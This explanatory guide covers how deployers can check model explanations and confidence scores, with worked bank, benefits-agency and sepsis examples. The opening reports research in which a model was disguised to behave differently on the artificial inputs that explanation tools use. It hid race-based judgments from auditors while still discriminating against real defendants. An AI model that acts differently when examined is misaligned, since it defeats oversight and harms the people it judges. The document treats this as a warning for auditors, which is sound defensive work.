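LIME and SHAP both run the model on artificial cases. Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest provider could exploit this with a model that treats artificial cases differently from real ones. Using the COMPAS data, they disguised a model that judged defendants by race alone in this way. LIME then ranked an irrelevant input as most important for every defendant tested, and SHAP ranked something other than race first for 84 percent of them. The disguised models still gave the racist model's answer for all real defendants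 in the LIME test and for 91 percent in the SHAP test.

*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) later found that deception can be simpler, because a provider can change the explanation just by encoding the inputs differently. An honest provider could do this by accident, for example by recording ages in bands instead of years. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reviews proofs that an auditor who relies on post-hoc explanations can be misled even when the model's predictions are public.

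A bank should therefore never accept a list of factors as evidence that a model does not discriminate. Comparing outputs for real people from different groups would have exposed the disguised models, because they still discriminated against real defendants.

### Heat maps that ignore the model

For images, an attribution is usually a heat map that colours the pixels that supposedly mattered most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested such maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output. A network with random weights has lost everything it learned, so a faithful map should change substantially. Maps from Gradients and GradCAM did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM barely changed and resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines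 without any training. A doctor might find such an outline of a tumour convincing even if the network had learned nothing about tumours.

The result of this test depends on the images. Guided Backpropagation passed when *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the right answer. In a picture of a single object, a faithful map may look much like an outline anyway. Researchers still use the test on new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), where the maps changed greatly after randomisation. A hospital should ask for results on images like its own, including some where the obvious object does not determine the right answer.

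### A checking procedure

The bank can check its explanations on a sample of recent refusals before sending any to applicants. It should repeat the checks whenever it changes the model, the reference group or the explanation software.

The deployer should start by varying the reference group. Two reasonable choices are all applicants who narrowly passed, or only the ones most similar to the refused applicant. If the main reason for refusal differs between the two groups, the letter can include both.

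The bank should then rerun the explanation software on the same model with other seeds to check for sampling error, which a larger sample should reduce. Separately, it should retrain the model with other seeds to see whether the reason depends on chance in training. Even if it does, the original explanation may still be correct, because it describes the model that scored the applicant.

Next, the bank should change the inputs named in the explanation to realistic values and check whether the output changes. In the two-input example, giving the applicant the arrears of approved high-debt borrowers lowers the average prediction from 40 percent to 10 percent. Giving the applicant those borrowers' debts instead lowers it only to 24 percent, so arrears are the better main reason when comparing the applicant with those borrowers. The bank should also test inputs that the explanation does not name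 in the same way, and change some inputs in pairs to find combined effects.

Finally, the bank should run the software on a model whose true reasons it knows, such as a points table. The test model should include an input that does not affect its output, two correlated inputs, and two that raise the risk only in combination. The bank can also adapt the randomisation test by training a copy of its real model on shuffled outcomes. If the software gives much the same reasons for the copy as for the original, those reasons do not depend on what the original learned about default.

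Each check supports a different statement. The pass marks here are invented:

| Check | Pass mark | What the bank may say after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Other reference groups | Same main reason in 95 of 100 refusals | The main reason rarely depends on which of the tested groups the bank uses |
| Same model, other seeds | Same stated reasons in 99 of 100 refusals | Sampling error in the software rarely affects the reasons |
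| Retrained model | Same main reason in 90 of 100 refusals | Another model trained in the same way would usually give the same main reason |
| Changed inputs | In 95 of 100 refusals, improving each named factor lowers the risk, and no unnamed factor lowers it more | The model's outputs depend on the named factors, and the letters rarely omit a stronger one |
| Known model | Correct main reason in 95 of 100 cases, and the ignored input never appears | The software finds the true reasons in models like the test model |

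A bank that passes all five checks can write, "Compared with applicants who narrowly qualified, your overdue payments did most to raise our model's estimate of your risk." It can't write that overdue payments make the applicant more likely to default, because the checks cover only the model, not the applicant's future. It also can't promise approval once the applicant has paid, unless it has run that counterfactual and will honour the result. Even if the checks pass on 100 refusals, any one letter could still be wrong, so if an applicant disputes a reason, the bank should change that input in the applicant's record and run the model again.

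## Producing and checking confidence scores

A list of factors can accurately show how a model reached an output even when the output is wrong, so a reviewer also needs a sound confidence score to decide how far to rely on the output. Most models can produce a score with almost no extra computation, but checking the score takes hundreds of cases with known outcomes.

### What the number refers to

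The bank's model gives an applicant an 18 percent risk of default, and the bank sends everyone above 15 percent to a loan officer. Software could turn this one result into three different scores:

- The probability of the predicted event, which is 18 percent.
- The probability that the output is right. If the screen shows "will repay", this is 82 percent.
- The distance from the threshold. The applicant is only 3 points above it, so the screen might show "Confidence: low".

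All three are correct, but an officer who mistakes the 82 percent for the risk of default will refuse a fairly ordinary applicant. Labels are no safer than numbers, because if "Confidence: high" means "far from the threshold", it applies equally to an applicant with a 2 percent risk of default and one with a 60 percent risk.

Some scores aren't probabilities. The Epic Sepsis Model, which US hospitals use to warn staff about sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that a score of 60 did not mean a 60 percent risk of sepsis.

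The interface should therefore name the event and the period, as in "Estimated chance of default within twelve months: 18%". If a score gives the chance that an output is right, the interface should also state what counts as right. At the agency, "85%" could mean that senior caseworkers would agree with 85 in 100 such recommendations, or that 85 in 100 would be upheld on appeal.

### Measuring calibration

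A score is *calibrated* if it matches the observed share of correct outputs. Of all the outputs marked 0.8, 80 percent should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this as

P(output is right | score = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* from 0 to 1

Suppose the agency runs its system on 1,000 old claims and compares the recommendations with the decisions of senior caseworkers:

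| Score | Outputs | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 320 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 400 | 280 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*, which averages the gaps and weights each by its share of the outputs:

0.4 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06

Real scores take many different values, so the software first sorts them into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9. The formula ignores whether a gap is positive or negative, so overconfidence in one bin can't cancel underconfidence in another. The system here is overconfident at high scores and underconfident at low ones. Its average score is 0.74 and it is right 72 percent of the time, so comparing the two averages would show a gap of only 0.02.

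For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe the *maximum calibration error*, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.10 here. A large gap in a small bin may be due to chance. The gap of 0.10 is almost three times the typical sampling error with 120 right out of 200, but it would be unremarkable with 12 right out of 20.

When an event is rare, a small calibration error can be misleading. Dutta and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.05 for the sepsis model, using a definition of sepsis that 2.9 percent of hospital visits met. A program that gave every patient a risk of zero would have a lower error, 0.029. A hospital should compare any model's calibration error with that of such a program.

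### Calibrated scores that do not separate cases

The agency could get a calibration error of zero on its 1,000 claims by printing 0.72 on every one. A caseworker would learn nothing from this about which claims to check. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) calls the missing property *sharpness*, which is how much the share of correct outputs varies from one score to another. The paper splits a score's average squared error into three parts:

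mean squared error = variance of the outcomes − sharpness + lack of calibration

For the agency's claims, counting a right output as 1 and a wrong one as 0, this gives

0.2020 = 0.2016 − 0.0056 + 0.0060

The sharpness is small, because outputs marked 0.9 are right only 20 percentage points more often than outputs marked 0.5. It doesn't make up for the poor calibration, since printing 0.72 on every claim would give a squared error of 0.2016, slightly lower than the real scores give.

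The AUC, the ranking measure from the credit comparison, leads to the same conclusion. It is only about 0.60 for the agency's scores, counting each tie between a right and a wrong output as half. A provider that reports only calibration error leaves out the AUC, so the agency should ask for both figures.

### The same score in two groups

The accuracy of the 400 outputs marked 0.9 could also differ between groups of claimants. Suppose 300 of them concern physical conditions, with 264 right, and 100 concern psychiatric conditions, with 56 right. The score of 0.9 is then close to the actual accuracy for physical conditions, which is 88 percent, but far too high for psychiatric conditions, where only 56 percent of outputs are right. A caseworker who trusts the 0.9 on a psychiatric claim is relying on an output that is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

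Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score can be wrong for individual cases. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) explains that a well-calibrated predictor of coin tosses might answer 50 percent because it has identified a coin as fair, or because it can't tell apart two coins with opposite biases. The error in the second case is called *grouping loss*. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, found it in modern neural networks for images and language, especially when the data differed from the training data.

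The agency can look for grouping loss by repeating the calibration table for each group it has reason to worry about. This can reveal a problem but can't rule one out, since the claims may differ in a way nobody thought to check. *Experts Don't Cheat* makes the same point mathematically, noting that one can show that grouping loss is at least a certain size, but it is difficult to show that it is no larger.

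### Recalibration

Neural networks are often overconfident. Guo and colleagues compared a small network from the 1990s with a much deeper modern one on the same images. The modern network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. One likely reason is that training can reduce the error measure by raising the network's confidence, even after the network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly.

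*Recalibration* corrects the scores without changing the model. It needs *held-out data*, which are cases with known outcomes that the provider did not use for training. The simplest method, *histogram binning*, replaces each score with the share of correct outputs in its bin. At the agency, 0.9 becomes 0.8, 0.7 stays the same and 0.5 becomes 0.6. The squared error falls from 0.2020 to 0.1960, so the scores are now better than giving every output the same score. *Isotonic regression* is similar, but it also chooses the edges of the bins and never reverses the order of two scores.

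Other methods fit a smooth formula, which needs less data. *Temperature scaling* divides the model's raw scores by a single number. For a choice between two answers, the raw score is equivalent to the log-odds of the confidence score *p*, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Dividing by 1.585 correctly turns the agency's 0.9 into 0.8, but it turns 0.7 into 0.63 and leaves 0.5 unchanged, both of which are too low. *Platt scaling* multiplies the raw score by one number and adds another. Multiplying by 0.45 and adding 0.41 turns the three scores into 0.80, 0.69 and 0.60, which are almost exactly right.

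Temperature scaling worked surprisingly well on most of the datasets Guo and colleagues tested, where the main problem was general overconfidence. It can't fix the scores of a system like the agency's, which is overconfident about some claims and underconfident about others. The agency should fit any correction on half of its held-out claims and measure calibration error on the other half, because any method will look good on the claims used to fit it.

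Recalibrating both groups together doesn't remove the difference between them. The new score of 0.8 is too low for the physical claims and still 24 points too high for the psychiatric ones. The agency would have to recalibrate each group separately, which requires enough held-out claims from both. Recalibration also doesn't improve the ranking of the cases, because the same claims stay at the top when every 0.9 becomes 0.8.

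### When the population changes

All these methods assume that future cases come from the same population as the held-out ones. Suppose the bank calibrates its model in a good year and a recession then doubles every applicant's odds of default. Applicants with a score of 18 percent now default about 31 percent of the time. The model still ranks applicants in the same order, so a bank that monitors only the AUC will not notice that the scores are too low.

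Monitoring the applications might not help either, since the applicants may have the same incomes and debts as before. The direct test is to compare predicted and actual default rates, but the bank has to wait twelve months for each outcome. In the meantime, it can watch an earlier sign, such as the share of new borrowers who miss their first payment. It should also decide in advance how large a gap between predicted and actual default rates will lead it to recalibrate the score or remove it from the screen.

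Outputs and confidence scores can both become less reliable when the inputs change. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large 2019 comparison in which accuracy and calibration both got worse as the data moved away from the training data. Reviewers most need a reliable score when outputs are less accurate, so relying on the score in these cases leads them to make more errors.

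### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals were using the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model before outsiders had adequately tested it. Epic, which makes hospital records software, had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on nearly 40,000 stays at their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12 percent of those patients had sepsis. The model also missed 67 percent of the patients who developed sepsis, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*.

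Much of the difference came from what each side counted as a correct prediction. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) showed how much the timing matters in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, which covered 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The AUC was 0.87 for all predictions up to discharge and 0.62 for those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they also excluded predictions made after staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment. The model had mostly been identifying patients whom the staff already suspected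 of having sepsis.

Epic objected that the 2021 study defined sepsis differently and had not calibrated the model to the hospital's own patients. The first objection is fair, since no score can be calibrated to two definitions at once. The second is weaker, because recalibration would have changed which score should trigger an alert but not how the model ranked patients, so it could not have raised the AUC of 0.63. Only retraining the model could have done that.

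Epic did change the model. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that the company began work on a new version in February 2021, before the study appeared, and adopted an international consensus definition of sepsis. Hospitals now train the model on their own patients before using it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, and it outperformed the old one at all of them:

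| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A score of 30 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory, although both had trained the model locally. A doctor who moved between them would have to relearn the scale. Local training did not turn the score into a probability either. At the Boston-area hospitals that Dutta and colleagues studied, at most half of the flagged patients had sepsis, whatever the threshold.

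Wong and colleagues also warn that a model can change the data used to judge it. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Because the study's definition of sepsis includes these orders, the alert can then look correct because of the treatment it prompted. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version was introduced, which makes a large effect unlikely. They advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

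### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible answers, rather than one answer with a confidence score, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. The guarantee holds for any model, however inaccurate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most widely used version.

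Suppose the agency's system chooses between four outcomes: refusal, or a low, middle or high rate of benefit. The agency wants sets of outcomes that contain the right one 90 percent of the time, and it has 499 old claims, called *calibration cases*, that senior caseworkers have decided afresh.

1. Run the system on the 499 claims and note the probability it gives to the right outcome of each.
2. Subtract that probability from 1. The result is the claim's *conformal score*, which is high when the model was badly wrong.
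3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take number (499 + 1) × 0.9 = 450 as the cut-off. Suppose the 450th smallest score is 0.75.
4. For a new claim, include every outcome whose conformal score is no higher than the cut-off. Here that means every outcome with a probability of at least 0.25.

If the system gives a new claim probabilities of 0.50 for refusal, 0.30 for the low rate, 0.15 for the middle rate and 0.05 for the high rate, the set is "refuse or low rate". The caseworker can then look for evidence that separates these two outcomes. If refusal has a probability of 0.85, the set contains only "refuse".

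The guarantee assumes that the new claim comes from the same population as the 499. The conformal score of its right outcome is then equally likely to take any of the 500 places in the combined order, so the chance that it is among the first 450 is 450/500, or 90 percent. The 90 percent figure is an average over all the sets of calibration cases the agency might have drawn. With the 499 claims it did draw, the true rate will usually be between about 87 and 93 percent.

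Angelopoulos and Bates stress that the guarantee doesn't make the sets useful. With a poor model, the sets may contain nearly every outcome. Small sets can also be useless. If 10 percent of borrowers default, the bank could meet a 90 percent target by printing "will repay" for everyone, but the set would be wrong for every borrower who defaults. The bank could avoid this by using separate cut-offs for borrowers who repaid and borrowers who defaulted. For a yes-or-no outcome, though, a calibrated probability is usually more informative than a set.

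### Coverage for each group

The share of sets that contain the right answer is called their *coverage*, and the guarantee applies only to overall coverage. For example, 100 of 1,000 claims to the agency might include handwritten medical letters, which the system reads badly. The sets for those claims might contain the right answer only 60 times, while the sets for the other 900 contain it 840 times, or about 93 percent. Overall coverage would still be 900 out of 1,000, which meets the 90 percent guarantee.

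No method can guarantee 90 percent coverage for every individual claim without assumptions about the data. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) explains that, for numerical predictions, any method with such a guarantee would need intervals of infinite average length. A deployer can therefore only choose which groups the guarantee applies to.

The most direct way is to calculate a separate cut-off for each group. If 49 calibration claims include handwritten letters, the cut-off for such claims is the 45th smallest of their scores. But with so few claims, the true coverage could easily be anywhere from 80 to 97 percent. With fewer than nine, the cut-off would have to be higher than the largest available score, so the set has to include every outcome.

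Recent methods are designed to protect groups without dividing the data so finely. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (Zhong, Tai and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them. One method picks the most relevant sensitive attribute, such as sex, for each case, and another learns the groups from the data. A third calibrates each case on the cases most similar to it. On hospital records, several of these methods improved coverage for sensitive groups, but often by making the prediction sets much larger. The method based on similar cases also gave unstable results across runs.

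Zhong and colleagues' method learns a few recurring patterns of error and treats each case as a mixture of them, so that information from cases with similar errors can be used for a rare type of case. It doesn't require anyone's sensitive attributes at prediction time. In their experiments, it reduced the differences in coverage between groups, and its sets were as small as those of the other methods or smaller. However, they prove a guarantee only for overall coverage, so the agency would have to measure the coverage for handwritten letters itself.

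How much precision is lost by protecting a group also depends on the method. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) examined predictions of Alzheimer's progression, each given as a band around the expected course. A standard method gave 44 percent of high-risk subgroups too little coverage. The paper's group-wise method and an established alternative both corrected this. For rare clinical subgroups, the alternative needed bands 1.68 times as wide as the standard ones, while the paper's method achieved the same coverage with bands up to about 35 percent narrower than the alternative's.

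Wider bands or larger sets for one group reflect the system's uncertainty more accurately than narrow ones that are often wrong, though they may look unfair. If the sets for claims with handwritten letters usually contain three of the four outcomes, the agency knows that the system is of little use for such claims.

### Letting the system abstain

A deployer can also have the system *abstain*, which means giving no answer when its score is below a threshold and leaving the case to a person. A higher threshold sends more cases to manual review and should leave fewer errors among the rest. The scores for the 1,000 claims in the calibration example give the agency these options:

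| Lowest score the system may answer with | Claims answered | Wrong answers | Error rate | Claims sent to manual review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 280 | 28% | 0 |
| 0.7 | 800 | 200 | 25% | 200 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 80 | 20% | 600 |

Researchers use "coverage" to mean the share of claims the system answers, which is unrelated to the coverage of conformal sets. The agency would have to review 600 claims by hand to reduce the error rate only from 28 to 20 percent, because the scores barely separate right outputs from wrong ones. An agency that read the 0.9 as a 90 percent chance of being correct would expect an error rate of 10 percent, but the actual rate would be 20 percent.

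The agency should therefore base the threshold on the error rate it observes, not on the score. It should choose the threshold on one set of held-out claims and confirm the error rate on another, since the best of many thresholds tried on one set may have done well by chance. It also has to weigh the cost of reviews against the cost of errors. With the costs in the earlier example, a review is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above one in fifteen, so the agency should review all 1,000 of these claims.

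Abstention can also widen the gap in error rates between groups. Suppose the 100 psychiatric claims marked 0.9 are the only psychiatric claims among the 1,000. Without abstention, the system is wrong on 44 percent of them and 26 percent of the others. If it answers only claims marked 0.9, its overall error rate falls, but it is still wrong on 44 percent of the psychiatric claims, compared with 12 percent of the other claims it answers. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows that this is a general risk of abstention and sets out conditions under which abstaining helps.

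According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), uncertainty tends to be concentrated in under-represented groups, so a system that abstains when unsure sends their cases to unaided human decision-makers more often. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claimants submit medical records in a foreign language, and the system abstains on 65 of their claims and on 135 of the other 900. Their claims are a tenth of the total but about a third of the manual queue. If a manual decision takes six weeks longer, these claimants bear much of the delay.

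A careful caseworker may well decide more accurately than the system, so manual review isn't necessarily worse for the claimant. To find out, the agency has to record, for each group, how many claims go to manual review, how long they wait and how many of the decisions are wrong.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A threshold on the confidence score does not reliably catch cases that the system was never built for. A model that classifies files as "grant" or "refuse" has to divide 100 percent between those two labels for every file, and it has no third label for files unlike those it was trained on.

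The bank's model could have the same problem with a data-entry error. Suppose its formula lowers the log-odds of default by 0.1 for each year in the current job, and an applicant with eight years in the job has a risk of 18 percent. If a clerk enters 96 months in the field for years, the formula subtracts another 8.8 and returns a risk of about 0.003 percent, which is an extremely confident prediction from an impossible input.

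Conversely, an input can be familiar and still hard to decide. The agency's system may have seen thousands of files in which an older assessment contradicts a newer letter, but a low score for such a file is still appropriate. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that methods based on a model's uncertainty confuse unfamiliar inputs with hard ones. Methods that measure a case's distance from the training data in the network's internal representations have a similar flaw, since a case can be far away without being of a new kind. Li and colleagues found that larger models and more data don't remove the problem.

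A deployer therefore needs checks that look at the input itself. The easiest are written rules based on the system's intended purpose. The bank can reject any application that lists more years in the job than the applicant has been an adult. If the provider tested the system only on physical claims, the agency can send every psychiatric claim to a caseworker. It can also send the caseworker every file with a page the scanner could not read.

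Rules catch only problems that somebody foresaw. For the rest, the deployer can add an *outlier detector*, a separate program that learns what ordinary inputs look like and scores how unusual each new one is. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (2021) found that such detectors worked better on standard image tests than the existing methods it compared them with. Li and colleagues caution that programs estimating how common an input is have fundamental limits.

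The conformal method can set the alarm level. The agency scores 499 ordinary claims for strangeness and uses the 495th smallest score as the cut-off, since 500 × 0.99 = 495. On average, no more than 1 percent of ordinary claims will then set off a false alarm. The guarantee doesn't cover how many unfamiliar claims the detector will catch, so the agency has to test this by planting some, such as psychiatric files, letters in other languages and scans with missing pages, and counting the alarms. The detector may also react to harmless changes. If the agency redesigns its claim form, every file may look strange, and the agency will need a new sample of ordinary claims before the alarms are useful again.

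## Getting usable confidence from a language model

The bank's loan model returns a probability that the bank can check against repayments. A language model returns text, so before the agency's screen can show "Confidence: 85%", the provider has to choose a way of producing that number. There are four common methods:

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The provider must return them | Almost none | Close to 100% once the model has reasoned its way to an answer |
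| Stated confidence | Text output only | One extra line or request | Much the same high number for every case |
| Agreement across repeated answers | Text output, with random sampling | Roughly ten times the computing | Full agreement on a wrong answer |
| Separate predictor | Past cases marked right or wrong and, for some versions, the model's internal states | Little per case, but many marked cases in advance | Less reliable on new kinds of case |

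### Token probabilities

A 70 percent probability for "refuse" is the model's estimate of how likely the text is to continue with that word. The agency instead wants to know how likely senior caseworkers are to agree that the claim should be refused.

A language model can split its probability between different wordings of the same answer, so the probability of one wording can understate the probability of the answer. If the model gives 40 percent to "refuse" and 30 percent to "reject", the probability of a negative answer is 70 percent. The agency can mostly avoid this problem by making the model choose from fixed labels.

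A bigger problem arises when the model reasons before it answers. Suppose it writes a page of reasoning that ends "the claimant therefore does not qualify". It will then almost certainly write "refuse" next, even if another run on the same file would have argued for granting the claim. The probability of "refuse" shows only how well the word fits the preceding reasoning, which may be wrong.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Their model was right 63 percent of the time, but the probabilities of its answer tokens had a calibration error of 0.36. Those probabilities still had an AUC of 0.72, the best of any method in that test. Token probabilities can therefore be far too high and still help sort right answers from wrong ones.

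The probabilities may also carry no information about the case. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) gave two older open models the records of 660 hospital patients and asked whether each patient had a particular condition. The probabilities they derived from the answer tokens ranked patients no better than chance. They all fell between 0.323 and 0.337, although 43 percent of the patients had sepsis and only 11 percent had heart failure.

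Some developers instead average the token probabilities over the whole reasoning text. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) warns that the text's length affects these averages, and that this effect can be mistaken for a signal about correctness.

### Confidence stated in words or numbers

The provider can ask the model how sure it is, but the answer is also generated text and may not match the model's accuracy. A word such as "likely" has no fixed numerical value, so the agency would have to count how often outputs marked "likely" are right.

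In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88 percent confidence and were right 79 percent of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

One of the tests asked models to guess a person's age at death and state the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. The researchers calculated the true chance from US life tables. For guesses within one year, the models stated 34 percent on average, but the true figure was 10 percent. They stated 81 percent for guesses within 20 years, when the true figure was 92 percent. A caseworker would therefore get the most misleading scores on the hardest claims.

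A model's stated confidence scores can also be nearly constant. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* tested older models on X-rays, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4 percent of the images.

### Agreement across repeated answers

A model that is guessing may give a different answer when asked the same question again. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) turned this into a score in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Their software asks the same question about ten times, groups answers that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer.

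The measure of spread is called *semantic entropy*. The simplest version needs only the answers themselves. In the formula that *HalluScan* (2026) gives, *pₖ* is the share of answers in group *k*:

*H* = −Σ *pₖ* ln *pₖ*

Suppose ten runs on one benefit claim produce six grants, three refusals and one "unclear". The entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The entropy is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. With three possible outcomes, it can't exceed ln 3, or about 1.10, so 0.90 is a lot of disagreement. *HalluScan* divides by ln 10, the maximum for ten different answers, which would give 0.39 and make the disagreement look mild. An agency with three labels should divide by ln 3, which gives 0.82.

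Now suppose the scanner failed on a consultant's letter that would have won the claim. All ten runs use only the older assessment and recommend refusal, so the entropy is zero even though the recommendation is wrong. Agreement between runs can't reveal an error they all make, whether it comes from the file, the instructions or the model's training. Farquhar stressed this limit in a statement from the University of Oxford (2024), adding that the most dangerous failures occur when a system is "confident and systematic".

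Ten runs can also miss uncertainty. If the model recommends granting a claim in one run out of ten on average, ten runs have a 35 percent chance of all recommending refusal (0.9 to the power of 10). The agency also needs to keep random sampling on, because without it the runs will almost always agree, even when the model is uncertain.

Deciding which answers count as the same also requires judgement. Farquhar and colleagues' software once treated "1 October 1998" and "1998" as different answers and wrongly reported uncertainty. The agency has to decide whether two refusals on different grounds count as the same answer, and they don't for a caseworker who must give reasons.

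The method breaks longer texts into separate facts and generates questions that each fact would answer. To check a page of reasoning, the agency could, for example, repeatedly ask the model how far the claimant could walk in September. The extra runs and comparisons take roughly ten times the computing of a single answer, according to a blog post by the Oxford group OATML, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024).

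Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignored meaning. This suggests that many of the models' errors were arbitrary. But the models tested, such as LLaMA 2, are now old. If newer models make fewer arbitrary errors, repeated sampling may miss a larger share of the errors that remain.

### A separate predictor

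The provider can also train a second program to predict when the language model is wrong. This can be a *probe*, a small formula that takes the model's internal numbers as input, or a classifier that reads the question and the answer. Both learn from past outputs that someone has marked right or wrong. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trained probes to estimate semantic entropy from a single run, which takes less computation than repeated runs.

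A confidence predictor may fail on cases unlike those it was trained on. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, a classifier's calibration error was 0.07 on the kind of question it was trained on and 0.24 across six other datasets. A probe's error rose from 0.10 to 0.38.

Probes sometimes transfer better. *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (2026) trained them on questions about ordinary photographs and applied them to financial documents. When the language models rated their own answers, they gave confidence above 0.8 to as many as nine in ten of their mistakes. The probes cut that share by at least half and improved calibration, but they did not improve ranking. No method was best for every model and task.

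### How well current models do

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, tested six models on 2,000 medical exam questions. Their results, published in June 2026, include these:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
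| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

GPT-5 would have had an error at least as small if it had stated 91 percent for every question. The average error across models ranged from 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Each specialty had only 100 questions, so some of that difference may be due to chance.

Other medical studies measured whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and their results conflict. In *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, from January 2026, the confidence of ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 had no significant relation to accuracy. But *A comparative study of four large language models in treatment decision-making*, which used real cases of a hip disorder, found a strong relation for GPT-5. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes gave high confidence to wrong conclusions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave mid-scale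 confidence even when it was right.

Legal and financial results are mostly worse. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (August 2026) reported high-confidence error rates of 31.7 percent for Meta AI, 15.0 percent for Perplexity AI and 6.7 percent for ChatGPT. On *ICBCBench* (June 2026), a test of financial research, only six systems had both good accuracy and good calibration. Three others, including Grok-3-deepsearch, had calibration errors above 80 percent. *Automated Analysis of Sustainability Reports* (2025) found errors as high as 0.684 on a task about EU sustainability reporting.

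*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026) tested newer models on questions that required them to find evidence. GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98 percent confidence on almost every answer and was right about 82 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried. The sixty-page benefit file, with its decisive letter from September, is closer to the buried condition than to an exam question.

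Good calibration on one task is weak evidence of good calibration on another. *BAS* (2026) found near-zero calibration errors for large models on medical multiple-choice questions but severe overconfidence on harder reasoning tasks.

### Why training produces overconfidence

Developers first train a language model to predict text. This stage tends to produce calibrated token probabilities, because the model scores worse if it assigns 90 percent probability to a continuation that occurs 70 percent of the time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's measurements for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after this stage and less so after *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts a model to produce outputs that earn a high reward.

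The reward can favour confidence in two ways. When it is based on human ratings, the model learns what raters like, and they often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). When it depends only on correctness, a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer.

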